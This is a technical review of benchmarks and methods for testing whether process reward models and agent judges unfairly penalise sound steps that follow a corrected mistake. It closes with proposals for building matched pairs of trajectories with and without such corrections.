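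*Socratic-PRMBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the subject because one of its six categories covers solvers checking their own work. Its 2,995 cases also come from GPT-4o inserting errors into correct solutions. In the 215 checking cases, the solver either overlooks a wrong conclusion or notices it and replaces it with another wrong one. These failed recoveries can show whether a judge accepts announced corrections too readily, but not whether it scores successful ones fairly. Four of the benchmark's twenty error types are again forms of redundancy.

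AgentProcessBench, a benchmark by Fan and colleagues, contains successful runs with mistakes. Its 200 tasks come from four sources: HotpotQA, where the agent answers questions by combining several facts; GAIA, which requires web research; BFCL, which tests sequences of tool calls; and τ²-Bench, where the agent serves a simulated customer. Five models attempted every task. Two people labelled each step and agreed on 89.1% of the steps before discussing the rest.

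Fan and colleagues report two metrics. StepAcc is the share of all steps on which the judge's label matches the human one. FirstErrAcc is the share of trajectories in which the judge and the annotators place the first −1 on the same step, or both find none. They value FirstErrAcc because trajectory length and the spread of an error to later steps don't affect it. For the same reason, it cannot detect a carry-over penalty. If an unflagged step counts as +1 and a flagged one as −1, judges A and B are both correct under FirstErrAcc on the recovered shopping solution, but A's StepAcc is 100% and B's is 40%.

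In a large test set, even StepAcc can barely reflect the problem. If a hypothetical 100 of the 8,509 steps followed a correction and a judge got them all wrong, its StepAcc would fall by only 1.2 percentage points. Fan and colleagues found that the two metrics correlate at 0.90 across judges. This correlation makes FirstErrAcc a fair guide to a judge's general quality, but it is not evidence about steps after a correction, because those steps contribute so little to either metric.

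The judges' instructions also differ slightly from the labelling scheme. The judges' prompt leaves corrective action out of its definition of +1 and mentions corrections only as a reason to stop giving −1 to the steps after an error. It also allows a 0 for a false statement that nothing later relies on, but the judge must use only the information available up to each step, so it cannot know whether later steps will rely on the statement. If a judge gives a correction 0 or labels a recovered mistake inconsistently, the prompt may be partly responsible.

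*AudioProcessBench* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) has the most explicit rule on corrections. Under this rule, a step after an error is correct if it does not build on the error, or if it corrects, retracts or abandons the error. The benchmark has 23,497 labelled steps in 3,872 solutions to questions about sound recordings. Two multimodal models labelled the steps first, and people then checked a sample of the solutions on which the models agreed and relabelled the disputed ones.

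The rule also labels many of the mistakes themselves as correct. Under the labelling prompt, a false claim is an error only if a later step leading to the answer relies on it, or if it appears in the answer. In the shopping problem, the total uses \$3, so even "the pens cost \$2.50" would be labelled correct. Judge A would then match the labels on four of the five steps and judge B on one. These labels distinguish the judges, but they also penalize judge A for flagging a false statement.

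Zhao and colleagues' prompt calls this condition the ProcessBench convention, but Zheng and colleagues' definition of an error does not include it. The two benchmarks may therefore treat recovered errors differently, which matters to anyone combining their results. The condition also makes recovered errors hard to find in the audio data, because a mistake that the solver corrected in time has the same label as a sound step. A researcher would have to read the solutions to find it.

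### A benchmark for recovery that tests agents

*ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) studies recovery directly, but it tests the agents that have to recover, not the judges that score them. In each of 10,626 cases, an agent receives the latest results from its tools and a partly completed plan in which something has gone wrong, such as a missing parameter or a step that ran before the one it depends on. The agent must explain the failure and revise the plan. A rubric rates whether the plan is well formed, how accurately the agent diagnosed the error, and how well it repaired the plan.

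One part of the rubric makes a preference for efficient recovery explicit. If an ideal run takes G rounds and the agent succeeds after T rounds, the agent's score is the smaller of 1 and G/T. If the agent fails, its score is 0. An agent that takes five rounds when an ideal run takes four therefore scores 0.80. A tester can calculate this deduction in advance instead of inferring it from a judge's scores.

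The data could still help test judges. Guan and colleagues made some cases by inserting 14 types of error into correct trajectories, and collected others from real runs. For an inserted error, the correct trajectory could serve as the clean version, the faulty one as the unrecovered version, and a successful repair by an agent as the recovered version. A researcher would have to check that the later steps match, because an agent may revise more of the plan than the error requires.

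The table compares what each benchmark offers for a test of recovered errors.

| Benchmark | Labels after the first error | Metric | Recovered errors | Matched clean version | What a tester can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | None | F1 for the first error | Unknown number, not marked | No | Whether the judge finds the first mistake |
| PRMBench | Every step | PRMScore | Not among its categories | Yes, in PRM800K | How the judge scores sound steps after an uncorrected error |
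| Socratic-PRMBench | Every step | Scores by error type | Failed corrections only | Yes, before the error was inserted | Whether the judge notices a bad correction |
| AgentProcessBench | Every step, with three labels | StepAcc and FirstErrAcc | Possible in successful runs; labels help to find them | No, only other runs of the same task | A rough indication of carry-over, after re-analysis |
| AudioProcessBench | Every step | PRMScore for first errors and for all errors | Unknown number, hidden by the labels | No, only other solutions to the same question | Whether the judge accepts steps that retract an error, once someone has found them |
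| ParaRecover | A rubric for the agent's reply | Plan, diagnosis and repair scores | Yes, when the agent succeeds | Yes, for inserted errors | How well agents recover, but nothing about judges |

### Re-analysing AgentProcessBench

None of these benchmarks contains the pairs needed for a direct test. AgentProcessBench comes closest among those with human step labels, because five models attempted each task and the labels help researchers find corrected mistakes. The following re-analysis is a proposal.

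1. Select successful runs in which a step with the human label −1 comes before a step with the label +1. Keep a run only if at least one other successful run of the same task has no −1.
2. Read each selected run. Confirm that the +1 step, or a step just before it, corrects the earlier error, and that the error left no lasting damage. If the agent merely moved on to an unrelated part of the task, put the run in a separate group for harmless errors that nobody corrected.
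3. Give the judge the complete runs and collect a label for every step. Use the same prompt for all runs, and state in it how to treat a correction.
4. In the recovered run, keep only the steps after the correction that the annotators labelled +1. Calculate R, the share of these that the judge also labels +1.
5. In the error-free runs, find steps that do the same work, such as the same tool call or the same part of the reply to the customer. Again keep only those with the human label +1, and calculate E, the share that the judge labels +1.
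6. Subtract R from E for each task, and average the differences so that every task counts equally.

A positive average means the judge rejects sound steps more often when they follow a corrected mistake. Suppose the judge accepts four of six later steps in a recovered run and nine of ten comparable steps in the error-free runs. The difference is 0.90 − 0.67 = 0.23.

Part of this gap may come from differences between the models that produced the runs, because the judge may score one model's writing or tool use higher than another's. As a partial check, the researcher can make the same comparison for the steps before the mistake. If the judge accepts four of five early steps in the recovered run and nine of ten in the others, a gap of 0.10 existed before the mistake, which leaves 0.13 for the mistake and its correction. But a prompted judge that reads the whole run may mark down the early steps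 because of the later mistake, and subtracting the early gap would then hide part of the bias.

The number of usable cases will be small. Of the 1,000 runs, 472 succeeded, and the published averages imply that these contain about 270 wrong steps. The number of recovered errors must be lower than that, because one error can make several steps wrong and agents leave some errors uncorrected. Many of the runs are also too short. A successful HotpotQA run averages 2.7 steps, which is barely enough for a mistake, a correction and a later step. Most of the usable runs would therefore probably come from BFCL and τ²-Bench, and the result might not apply to other kinds of task.

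Errors in the human labels matter more in a small sample. The two annotators initially disagreed on about one step in nine, and they may have disagreed more often at the point where an error stops affecting the work, which is where this analysis begins. They could also see labels suggested by three language models. When Fan and colleagues had a separate group relabel 100 trajectories without these suggestions, the new labels matched the originals on 84% of steps. For the selected runs, two new annotators should therefore relabel the later steps without seeing the existing labels or the judge's output.

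## What has been measured so far

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have run the full paired test on corrected mistakes. The closest is a May 2025 comparison in which Yang and colleagues gave three PRMs correct solutions with and without corrected mistakes. All three accepted fewer of the solutions with corrections. Other studies more often report the opposite fault, that judges give wrong steps too much credit.

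### Error-free and self-corrected solutions

Yang and colleagues built two test sets in which every solution ends with the correct answer. In the error-free set, every step is also correct. In the self-corrected set, each solution contains wrong steps that the solver later corrects. They measured how accurately each PRM judged whether the solutions were correct. Because all the answers are correct, this accuracy is the share of solutions that the PRM accepts.

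| Judge | Year | Error-free set | Self-corrected set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 2025 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 2023 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 2024 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.34 |

A carry-over penalty would produce drops like these, but so could other causes, and the paper's section on the comparison doesn't give enough detail to tell them apart.

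The most important missing detail is how Yang and colleagues turned the step scores into a verdict on the whole solution. Suppose a solution passes if its score is at least 0.5. Judge A, which marks down only the false pen price, then rejects the recovered shopping solution under the minimum score (0.10) and accepts it under the last score (0.95). If the study used the minimum, a perfect judge of single steps would accept none of the self-corrected solutions, and Qwen's 0.88 would mean that it missed the mistakes in most of them. If the study used the last score, 0.88 would mean that Qwen rarely marks down the final step for an earlier mistake, and Math-Shepherd would have rejected the final step in 73% of the solutions even though the answer was right. Yang and colleagues used the last score in their best-of-N experiments, so they may have done the same here.

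They also don't say whether the two sets cover the same problems or have solutions of similar length. Elsewhere in the paper, solutions average 6.9 steps for grade-school problems and 25.8 for AIME problems. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps at random, and a solution passes only if every step does. The judge would accept 87% of seven-step solutions and 59% of 26-step solutions, a 28-point gap due to length alone. Self-corrected solutions may also differ in style. Besides backtracking, *ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) describes speculative statements that lead nowhere and repeated subgoals in models' raw reasoning, which are rarer in polished answers.

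The size of the sets is also unknown. If each had 100 solutions, a number chosen only for illustration, the 95% margin of error would be about 7 points for Qwen's drop and 12 points for Math-Shepherd's. Small sets would leave the size of Qwen's drop uncertain but could hardly explain the other two drops. Yang and colleagues published the paper in the Findings of EMNLP in November 2025, and the abstract there gives no more detail about the sets or the decision rule.

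The comparison is still the best direct evidence available, which makes it plausible that Math-Shepherd and Skywork penalize corrected mistakes. A paired test would be needed to measure how much of each drop is due to those mistakes.

### Sound steps rejected and wrong steps accepted

The same study also tested judges on single steps. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which Yang and colleagues had trained to reason at length, wrote 800 solutions to problems from MATH500 (a set of 500 competition problems) and AIME 2024. OpenAI's o1 and human annotators supplied the step labels. If R and P are a judge's recall and precision for correct steps, then for every 100 correct steps in the test set it also accepts

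100 × R × (1/P − 1)

wrong ones. The last column of the table gives this number.

| Judge | Recall | Precision | Wrong steps accepted per 100 correct steps in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.972 | 0.634 | 56 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 0.376 | 0.863 | 6 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 0.351 | 0.936 | 2 |
| PRM trained on PRM800K | 0.963 | 0.640 | 54 |
| PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data | 0.994 | 0.613 | 63 |
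| Yang and colleagues' PRM | 0.806 | 0.850 | 14 |

Math-Shepherd and Skywork reject more than 60% of correct steps. Qwen rejects only 3% but accepts many wrong steps. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern on Socratic-PRMBench, also in May 2025. Qwen judged 90.8% of correct steps and 42.9% of wrong steps accurately, compared with 22.7% and 93.0% for Skywork.

Recall covers all correct steps together, so it does not measure carry-over, but combining it with the error-free set gives a hint. If Skywork rejected correct steps at the same rate everywhere, it would accept the last step of only about 35% of error-free solutions. It accepted 93% of these solutions. For Math-Shepherd, the figures are 38% and 79%. Both must therefore reject correct steps more often in some places than in others, and correct steps after a mistake are an obvious candidate.

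The 800 solutions may also be longer or harder than those in the error-free set, so earlier mistakes are not the only possible explanation. Li and colleagues also found that Math-Shepherd tends to flag correct steps early in a solution. A penalty carried over from earlier mistakes doesn't explain that pattern, since early steps have few mistakes before them.

The training data alone doesn't explain the harshness either. When Yang and colleagues trained their own PRM on the Math-Shepherd data, it accepted 99.4% of correct steps, while the released Math-Shepherd model accepted 37.6%. The base model, the input format or the threshold may account for the difference, so a tester can't predict how a judge will behave just from knowing which dataset it was trained on.

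Although Math-Shepherd rejected so many sound steps, it was no worse than the other judges at selecting answers. When the judges chose among 64 solutions by the last step's score, Math-Shepherd chose a correct answer for 77.8% of the MATH500 problems, compared with 77.6% for Qwen and 75.4% for Skywork. On AIME 2024, Math-Shepherd was right on 8 of 30 problems, Qwen on 5 and Skywork on 4. A judge that gives almost everything a low score can still choose well, because selection depends only on how the scores rank the solutions to one problem.

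### Training with and without the steps after an error

If truncated training data causes the penalty, labels for the steps after an error should help. Yang and colleagues tested this by training three versions of their PRM. They trained the first on every step, including those after an error, and the second on the same solutions only up to the first error. For the third, they also stopped at the first error but added solutions until it had as many labelled steps as the first version. The table converts their published accuracies into the number of problems for which each PRM chose a correct answer from N solutions.

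| Test set | Training data | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 32 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (500 problems) | Up to the first error | 382 | 387 | 388 | 390 |
| | Up to the first error, extra solutions | 385 | 394 | 396 | 396 |
| | Every step | 393 | 388 | 393 | 396 |
| AIME 2024 (30 problems) | Up to the first error | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| | Up to the first error, extra solutions | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
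| | Every step | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 |

On MATH500, labelling every step gained 1 to 11 problems when the number of solutions was the same. With equal numbers of labelled steps, it was ahead by 8 problems at N = 8, behind at 16 and 32, and level at 64. (Another table in the paper gives 393 instead of 396 for what appears to be the same model at N = 64.) The later steps seem to have helped mainly by supplying more labels from each solution, rather than by teaching the PRM anything special about recovery.

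On AIME 2024, the full version was ahead in all four columns, but only by one or two problems out of 30. The columns also use the same problems, so they are not independent confirmations.

The advantage is larger on a harder test in the appendix. Yang and colleagues had a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, write 32 solutions to each AIME 2024 problem, and kept 10 per problem, of which at most two were correct. Their PRM picked a correct solution on 16 or 15 problems, depending on how they divided the solutions into steps, compared with 11 or 10 for Qwen, the best of the existing PRMs. But their PRM also differs from Qwen in the amount and source of its training data, so we can't attribute the result to the labels after the first error.

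None of these experiments measures carry-over directly. One could test for it by scoring the error-free and self-corrected sets with the versions trained with and without the later steps. The published comparison on those sets covers only the three existing PRMs, so it is unknown whether the new labels reduced the drop.

### Too much credit for wrong steps

Work from 2026 focuses more on leniency. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, June 2026) argues that PRMs commonly give high scores to steps that are plausible but wrong. Its evidence comes from PRMBench and from judges released in 2025 or earlier. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 95.4% of the correct steps but caught only 30.7% of the wrong ones. ThinkPRM-7B, a generative PRM, accepted 83.3% and caught 50.9%. GenPRM-7B, also generative, showed the reverse pattern, accepting 52.3% and catching 73.9%,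 so the bias is not universal.

Agrawal and colleagues attribute it partly to unbalanced training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the step labels are positive, although only 14.2% of the complete solutions are correct. The usual loss function treats each step separately, so a PRM can do fairly well by approving most steps.

They also argue that leniency does more harm than harshness in best-of-N selection. Suppose that a share p of the sampled solutions is correct, that the judge accepts or rejects each solution as a whole, and that it wrongly accepts a share α of the incorrect ones. If it never rejects a correct solution, its accuracy approaches

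p / (p + (1 − p) × α)

as N grows. More samples cannot lift it above this ceiling. If the judge instead rejects some correct solutions but never accepts an incorrect one, its accuracy still approaches 100%, only more slowly.

This might suggest that a penalty on recovered errors matters little, since it leads the judge to reject correct solutions. But real judges make both kinds of mistake. If the judge also rejects a share β of the correct solutions, the same reasoning gives a ceiling of

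p × (1 − β) / (p × (1 − β) + (1 − p) × α).

For example, with p = 0.5 and α = 0.2, the ceiling is 83% when β is 0 and 71% when β is 0.5. Rejecting correct solutions therefore lowers the ceiling whenever the judge also accepts some incorrect ones. The loss would be greatest on problems where most correct solutions contain a corrected mistake.

Making a judge less lenient can also make it reject more correct steps. Agrawal and colleagues retrained the Qwen PRM to rank correct steps above wrong ones. On PRMBench, the share of wrong steps it accepted fell from 69.3% to 47.1%, but the share of correct steps it rejected rose from about 5% to 13%. PRMBench contains no corrected mistakes, so these figures do not show whether the additional rejections would fall on steps after a correction.

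In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, Qwen had the smallest drop on self-corrected solutions, but it also accepted far more wrong steps than the other two PRMs. Its small drop may therefore partly reflect missed mistakes instead of fair treatment of corrections.

### Judges of agents

Judges of tool-using agents also tend to be lenient. AgentProcessBench (Fan et al., August 2026) tested 20 prompted judges, the newest from around the start of 2026. The best, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with thinking on, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps. The best open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, matched it on 68.5%.

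Fan and colleagues show that a Gemini 3 Flash Preview judge and the Qwen judge both give +1 too often, Qwen more so. Both do worst on neutral steps, which they frequently label +1. These judges are therefore more likely to give a detour too much credit than too little. The result doesn't rule out a carry-over penalty, because a judge can score steps too high on average and still mark down the few that follow a corrected error.

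Fan and colleagues also tested the benchmark's rule that steps building on an uncorrected error are wrong. Judges chose among eight attempts at each GAIA task, first keeping those they predicted would succeed and then using the step labels to choose among them. The researchers ran this experiment once with the rule and once with instructions to judge each step independently.

| Judge | With the rule | Without the rule | Change in points | Implied change in tasks |
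|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.1% | 52.8% | +3.7 | +2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 64.2% | 50.9% | −13.2 | −7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 58.5% | 52.8% | −5.7 | −3 |

The last column is inferred from the published accuracies, which are all multiples of 1/53. This suggests that the test used 53 tasks. With so few tasks, even the largest change is uncertain. A net loss of seven could be seven losses and no gains, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time, or eleven losses and four gains, which would happen by chance about 12% of the time.

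Still, without the rule, the two stronger judges both did worse than the 56.6% they had reached by taking the first attempt they expected to succeed. Low scores for steps that build on an uncorrected error can evidently be useful. But the rule stops applying once the agent corrects the error, so the experiment does not support lowering the scores of sound steps after a correction.

Some judges may even favour visible repairs. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (April 2026), a benchmark that tests judgements of whole trajectories, includes a category for error recovery. Judges tended to reward an agent for trying again even when it only repeated the exact call that had failed. *OSReward* (July 2026) reported a related weakness in judges of agents that operate a computer. Two-thirds of these judges' errors were unfinished tasks accepted as successes, and their verdicts depended far more on the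 agent's own account than on the screenshots. Such a judge might give full credit for an announced correction without checking that it worked. Both findings concern failed repairs or unfinished tasks, so they don't rule out a penalty on successful recoveries.

### Matched tests from 2026

Several studies from 2026 compare matched versions of the same trajectory, but none appears to compare a clean version with one that contains a corrected mistake. Shihab and colleagues change the structure and phrasing of solutions without adding mistakes. *Reward Under Attack* (March 2026) rewords steps or makes them longer or shorter. *BabelJudge* (June 2026) damages a reference trajectory in nine ways, such as removing a step or cutting the run short, and always counts the reference as the correct version.

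Two studies from September 2026 use designs that would be easier to adapt. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) scripted correct runs of a customer-support agent and inserted a single fault into copies, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. This gave 100 clean and 300 faulty runs. The main measure is the share of faulty runs that a judge flags minus the share of the original clean runs that it flags.

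Subtracting the flag rate on clean runs from the flag rate on faulty runs makes a large difference. One judge, based on Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 99% of the faulty runs but also every clean run, so its paired difference was −0.01. Qwen2.5 14B, told to check each step, flagged none of the clean runs and had a paired difference of +0.83. However, both models date from 2024, and the faults in these runs were never corrected.

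*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) uses more recent judges, including V4-Flash and Qwen3.6. It starts from 720 solutions and makes four altered copies of each. In one copy, a randomly chosen number in the middle of the solution is wrong, but the final answer remains correct. This resembles a recovered error, but the solver never notices the wrong number. Another copy, in which the solver retracts the wrong number and restores the right one, would supply the recovered version.

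## Building pairs with and without a corrected mistake

A tester can build a pair in four ways: add a retraction to a solution that already contains a wrong number, start from a solution in which the solver actually corrected a mistake, match two independent solutions to the same problem, or, for agents, run a task twice from the same saved state. The studies discussed below built their material for other purposes, so the procedures here are proposals that adapt it.

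| Method | Starting material | Aligned steps | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert | A clean solution | Identical | Writing and checking each mistake and correction | The edit looks artificial |
| Cut | A solution with a natural correction | Identical after small repairs | Finding real corrections in long solutions | A later step still refers to the removed text |
| Match | Two independent solutions | Similar at best | Sampling and labelling many solutions | The solutions differ in more than the mistake |
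| Restart | A saved state of an agent's task | Identical if the tester replays the later actions | An environment that can restore its state | The two runs leave different side effects |

### Inserting a mistake and its correction

Insertion gives the tester the most control, which makes it the best place to start.

1. Check every step and the final answer of the clean solution.
2. Choose a step whose result the solver uses later, with at least two steps after it.
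3. Replace that step with a wrong version. Work through the rest of the solution without a correction, and confirm that the answer changes.
4. Add a correction that withdraws the wrong result and states the right one.
5. Copy the remaining steps from the clean solution unchanged.

For the shopping problem, this produces the following pair:

| Clean version | Recovered version |
|---|---|
| The notebooks cost 3 × \$4 = \$12. | The notebooks cost 3 × \$4 = \$12. |
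| | The pens cost 2 × \$1.50 = \$2.50. |
| The pens cost 2 × \$1.50 = \$3. | Checking that again, 2 × \$1.50 is \$3, not \$2.50, so the pens cost \$3. |
| The total is \$12 + \$3 = \$15. | The total is \$12 + \$3 = \$15. |
| The change is \$20 − \$15 = \$5. | The change is \$20 − \$15 = \$5. |

Without the correction, the change would be \$5.50, so the mistake affects the result. The last two steps are identical in both trajectories, so the tester can use them to calculate the carry-over penalty.

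*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (Chi and Wang, 2026) automates much of this for logic problems. Each solution step consists of facts, a rule and a conclusion. A symbolic prover, a program that checks whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules, first verifies that a solution is correct. The pipeline then picks a step and alters it in a way that fits the rule used there, for example by changing the conclusion or applying the rule backwards.

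For most error types, the prover then tests whether the altered conclusion still follows from the earlier steps. If it does, the pipeline discards the sample. This removes altered steps that are still true, such as "the pens cost less than the notebooks" in place of "the pens cost \$3". A rule applied backwards can lead to a true conclusion by luck, so for such errors the pipeline instead checks the direction of the rule and the order of the steps.

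The tester therefore knows where the first mistake is and what type it has. But Chi and Wang recompute all the later steps from the wrong conclusion, so their erroneous solutions are unrecovered versions. Let s be a sound step, e the mistake, u a step recomputed from the mistake, and c the correction. The three versions are then:

- clean: s₁, …, sₖ₋₁, sₖ, sₖ₊₁, …, sₙ
- unrecovered: s₁, …, sₖ₋₁, eₖ, uₖ₊₁, …, uₙ
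- recovered: s₁, …, sₖ₋₁, eₖ, c, sₖ₊₁, …, sₙ

To produce the recovered version, the tester has to add c and restore the original later steps. The tester must also remove the wrong conclusion from the prover's set of facts at the correction. Otherwise, it could contradict the right conclusion, and since anything follows from a contradiction in classical logic, the prover might then approve any later step.

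Chi and Wang translate both solutions into ordinary language using the same background, names and vocabulary. This keeps the wording similar but not necessarily identical, so a tester should translate each sound step once and copy the text into both versions. Their method works best for problems with an explicit logical form, and its templates limit the range of mistakes.

A precedent for adding corrections comes from instructional video. Loginova and Keller (2026), in *How to Correctly Make Mistakes*, describe PIE-V, a system that adds mistakes and corrections to recordings of everyday tasks. It works in stages:

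1. A planner chooses which steps to spoil and how. The person may leave out a step, add one, swap two, do the wrong one, or do the right one badly.
2. A simulator estimates whether the person would notice, how many steps later, and what they would do about it, such as redoing the step or undoing an extra one.
3. A language model rewrites the written procedure to include these events.
4. Another model checks that the mistakes are where the plan put them, that the procedure still makes sense, and that each correction repairs its mistake. It rewrites parts that fail.
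5. A video model generates new clips for the changed steps.

In one example, the person positions a bicycle wheel wrongly in the fork, stops, redoes the step, and then tightens the axle nuts as in the original.

PIE-V added 102 mistakes to 50 scenarios but only 27 corrections, because its simulated people often don't notice a mistake or don't act on it. A paired test needs a correction for every mistake, so a tester would stop simulating whether people notice and act. When PIE-V changes an object in one step, it also updates later mentions of that object to keep the procedure consistent. In the version with a corrected mistake, these updates must stop at the correction.

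PIE-V's extra steps appear to produce more convincing mistakes. Five raters compared it with a simpler method, in which GPT-5.2 received a clean procedure and instructions to add mistakes. The raters accepted 55% of the simpler method's deviations as real mistakes, compared with 89% for PIE-V using the same model. Their confidence-weighted score for broken logic fell from 25% to 6%. With Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller model, the gains were more modest, from 57% to 71% for real mistakes and from 36% to 30% for broken logic. PIE-V adds both planning and checking, so these figures don't show how much each contributes. Still, a tester who only asks a model to add a mistake and fix it should expect many of the changes to be harmless.

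### Choosing the mistakes

If every pair contains the same kind of mistake, the result may not apply to other kinds. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) altered numbers in correct solutions to word problems and observed whether models recovered. They distinguished three types of error, shown here for the shopping problem.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What the correction must withdraw |
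|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | The solver misstates a number that appeared earlier | The pens cost 2 × \$1.25 = \$2.50 | The unit price and the cost of the pens |
| Calculation | The solver gets a new number wrong | The pens cost 2 × \$1.50 = \$2.50 | The cost of the pens |
| Propagated | The solver uses the wrong new number again | The pens cost \$2.50, so the total is \$12 + \$2.50 = \$14.50 | The cost of the pens and the total |

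GPT-4, the only model tested on all three types, recovered most often from copying errors and least often from propagated ones. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 all recovered more often when a number was too high by 101 than when it was too high by 1. These models are well out of date, but the pattern makes sense because a solver has to notice a mistake before correcting it. A large share of naturally corrected mistakes are therefore probably obvious. A tester should include both obvious and subtle mistakes, and record the type and size of each so that the results can be broken down by both.

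Yee and colleagues also checked by hand that each altered number was essential to the answer, because automatic selection can pick one that isn't, such as the 7 in the name "horse #7". They discarded such cases from the two sets of calculation errors.

Their study separates recoveries in which the model writes that it made an error from those in which it silently continues with the right number. The main test should use announced corrections, because annotators may disagree about whether a silent one ends the error. Silent corrections can form a separate group.

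*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) provides three sets of ready-made mistakes. The most useful set contains 1,313 solutions to grade-school problems. GPT-4.1 inserted the errors, and Gemini 2.5 Flash confirmed that they led to wrong answers. Another set has 448 solutions with errors that models made on their own, so there are no clean originals to pair them with. The remaining 286 cases are trivial questions with a wrong answer, which leaves no later steps to compare.

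The benchmark tests whether models correct mistakes, not how judges score the corrections, so the tester has to supply them. For the benchmark, Tsui put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own answer, and 14 models without special training in long reasoning corrected it far less often in their own answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this gap by 89.3% on average, so it could help the tester produce corrections.

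A tester could use this to let a model write the correction. The tester would place the mistake in the model's answer, add "Wait", and let the model continue, then keep only the sentences that retract the mistake and attach the original later steps. The corrections would sound like a model's own, but they would all begin with "Wait", and a judge might react to that word. The tester could vary the opening with "But" and "However", which also worked, though less well.

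### Cutting out a natural mistake

A tester can also begin with a solution that a model corrected without any help, and remove the mistake to make the clean version.

1. Find a solution with the right final answer in which the solver corrects a mistake.
2. Mark the mistake, the correction, and everything in between that relies on the mistake.
3. Remove the marked text, but keep one plain statement of the right result.
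4. Search the later steps for references to the removed text, and repair them in both versions.
5. Read the clean version from the beginning, and confirm that every number in it has a source.

In the next pair, the solver uses the false pen price before noticing the mistake. The left column is an invented example of a naturally corrected solution.

| Original solution | Clean version after the cut |
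|---|---|
| The notebooks cost 3 × \$4 = \$12. | The notebooks cost 3 × \$4 = \$12. |
| The pens cost 2 × \$1.50 = \$2.50. | |
| The total is \$12 + \$2.50 = \$14.50. | |
| Wait, 2 × \$1.50 is \$3, not \$2.50, so \$14.50 is wrong too. | The pens cost 2 × \$1.50 = \$3. |
| The corrected total is \$12 + \$3 = \$15. | The total is \$12 + \$3 = \$15. |
| The change is \$20 − \$15 = \$5. | The change is \$20 − \$15 = \$5. |

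The word "corrected" makes no sense in the clean version, where nothing has gone wrong. If the tester deletes it only there, the step that gives the total will be worded differently in the two versions. The recovered version should therefore also say "The total is \$12 + \$3 = \$15". This small change to a natural solution keeps the two steps after the correction identical across the versions.

Some references to the mistake are harder to repair. If the solver writes "I already slipped once, so I'll check the total again", there is no reason for the extra check in the clean version. The tester can remove the check from both versions if nothing depends on it. Otherwise, discarding the pair is better.

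Finding suitable solutions can take longer than editing them. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models and used a language model to find each point where the solver stated a possible final answer. They call the text between two such answers a reflection. More than 90% of reflections kept the same answer, and for most models fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer into a right one.

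In a random sample of 100 solutions, the search found 426 possible answers, or a little over three reflections per solution after the first answer. If 2% of reflections correct an answer, a tester would need about 1,500 solutions to find 100 corrected answers. Many of these would be of little use, because a possible final answer tends to come late in the reasoning and may have few distinct steps after it.

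The count leaves out corrections to intermediate results, such as when a solver fixes the pen price before stating any answer. This is the kind of correction a paired test needs. Such corrections may be much more common than the ones counted, but the figures from Kang and colleagues don't measure how common.

Long solutions often repeat checks after reaching the right answer, and a tester may want to trim them. Kang and colleagues cut solutions off after a chosen answer, added the marker that ends the model's thinking, and let the model write its final response. The model gave a different answer in less than 0.5% of cases. Trimming the end of both versions is therefore fairly safe, but the result doesn't show that cutting from the middle is equally safe.

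Some apparent corrections aren't real. A solver might write "the pens cost \$3, not \$2.50" but still give a total of \$14.50. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, studied this with Qwen3-8B, which often solves a problem one way and then tries others. They inserted prompts that pointed out an early error and sorted the model's responses into three groups.

| Response to the prompt | During the first solution | During later solutions |
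|---|---|---|
| Real correction | 67.1% | About 5% |
| False correction, with the faulty reasoning continuing | 32.4% | 64.2% |
| No correction | 0.5% | 31.1% |

These figures come from prompted corrections, so they do not measure how often models' spontaneous corrections are false. They are still a good reason to look for material in first solutions and to trace every corrected result through the steps that use it.

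Clumsy editing biases the two methods in opposite directions. After an insertion, the recovered version contains the edit, so awkward wording can lower its score and exaggerate the penalty. After a cut, most of the editing is in the clean version, so awkward wording can lower that version's score and hide a penalty. If a judge scores the recovered version lower in both kinds of pair, poor editing is unlikely to be the cause.

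### Matching independent solutions

Matching creates pairs without editing any solutions. The tester samples many solutions to each problem, keeps those with the right answer, and labels the ones that contain a corrected mistake. The tester then pairs each labeled solution with a clean one that uses the same method and has a similar length. The re-analysis of AgentProcessBench proposed earlier is a small version of this.

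Kang and colleagues built similar pairs for about 6,000 problems, using solutions by Qwen3-8B. In each pair, one solution replaced a wrong answer with a right one, and the other stated only right answers. They trained other models on these solutions and found that the share with corrections made little difference to accuracy.

A tester who follows the same procedure should add two checks. The first is that the solution with the correction ends with the right answer, since a solver can reach the right answer and then abandon it. The second is that the other solution contains no corrected mistakes, since the solver may have fixed an intermediate one before stating its first answer.

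Most of the work is in sampling and labelling, so this method can produce far more pairs than careful editing can. However, two solutions rarely differ only in the mistake. One solver might add up the prices in the shopping problem, while another subtracts \$12 and then \$3 from \$20 without stating a total. The tester then has to compare steps that are similar but not identical, and can calculate only a rough carry-over penalty.

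Problem selection can also distort the result, because the pairs come mostly from problems of medium difficulty for the model. Easy problems produce few mistakes, and very hard ones produce few right answers.

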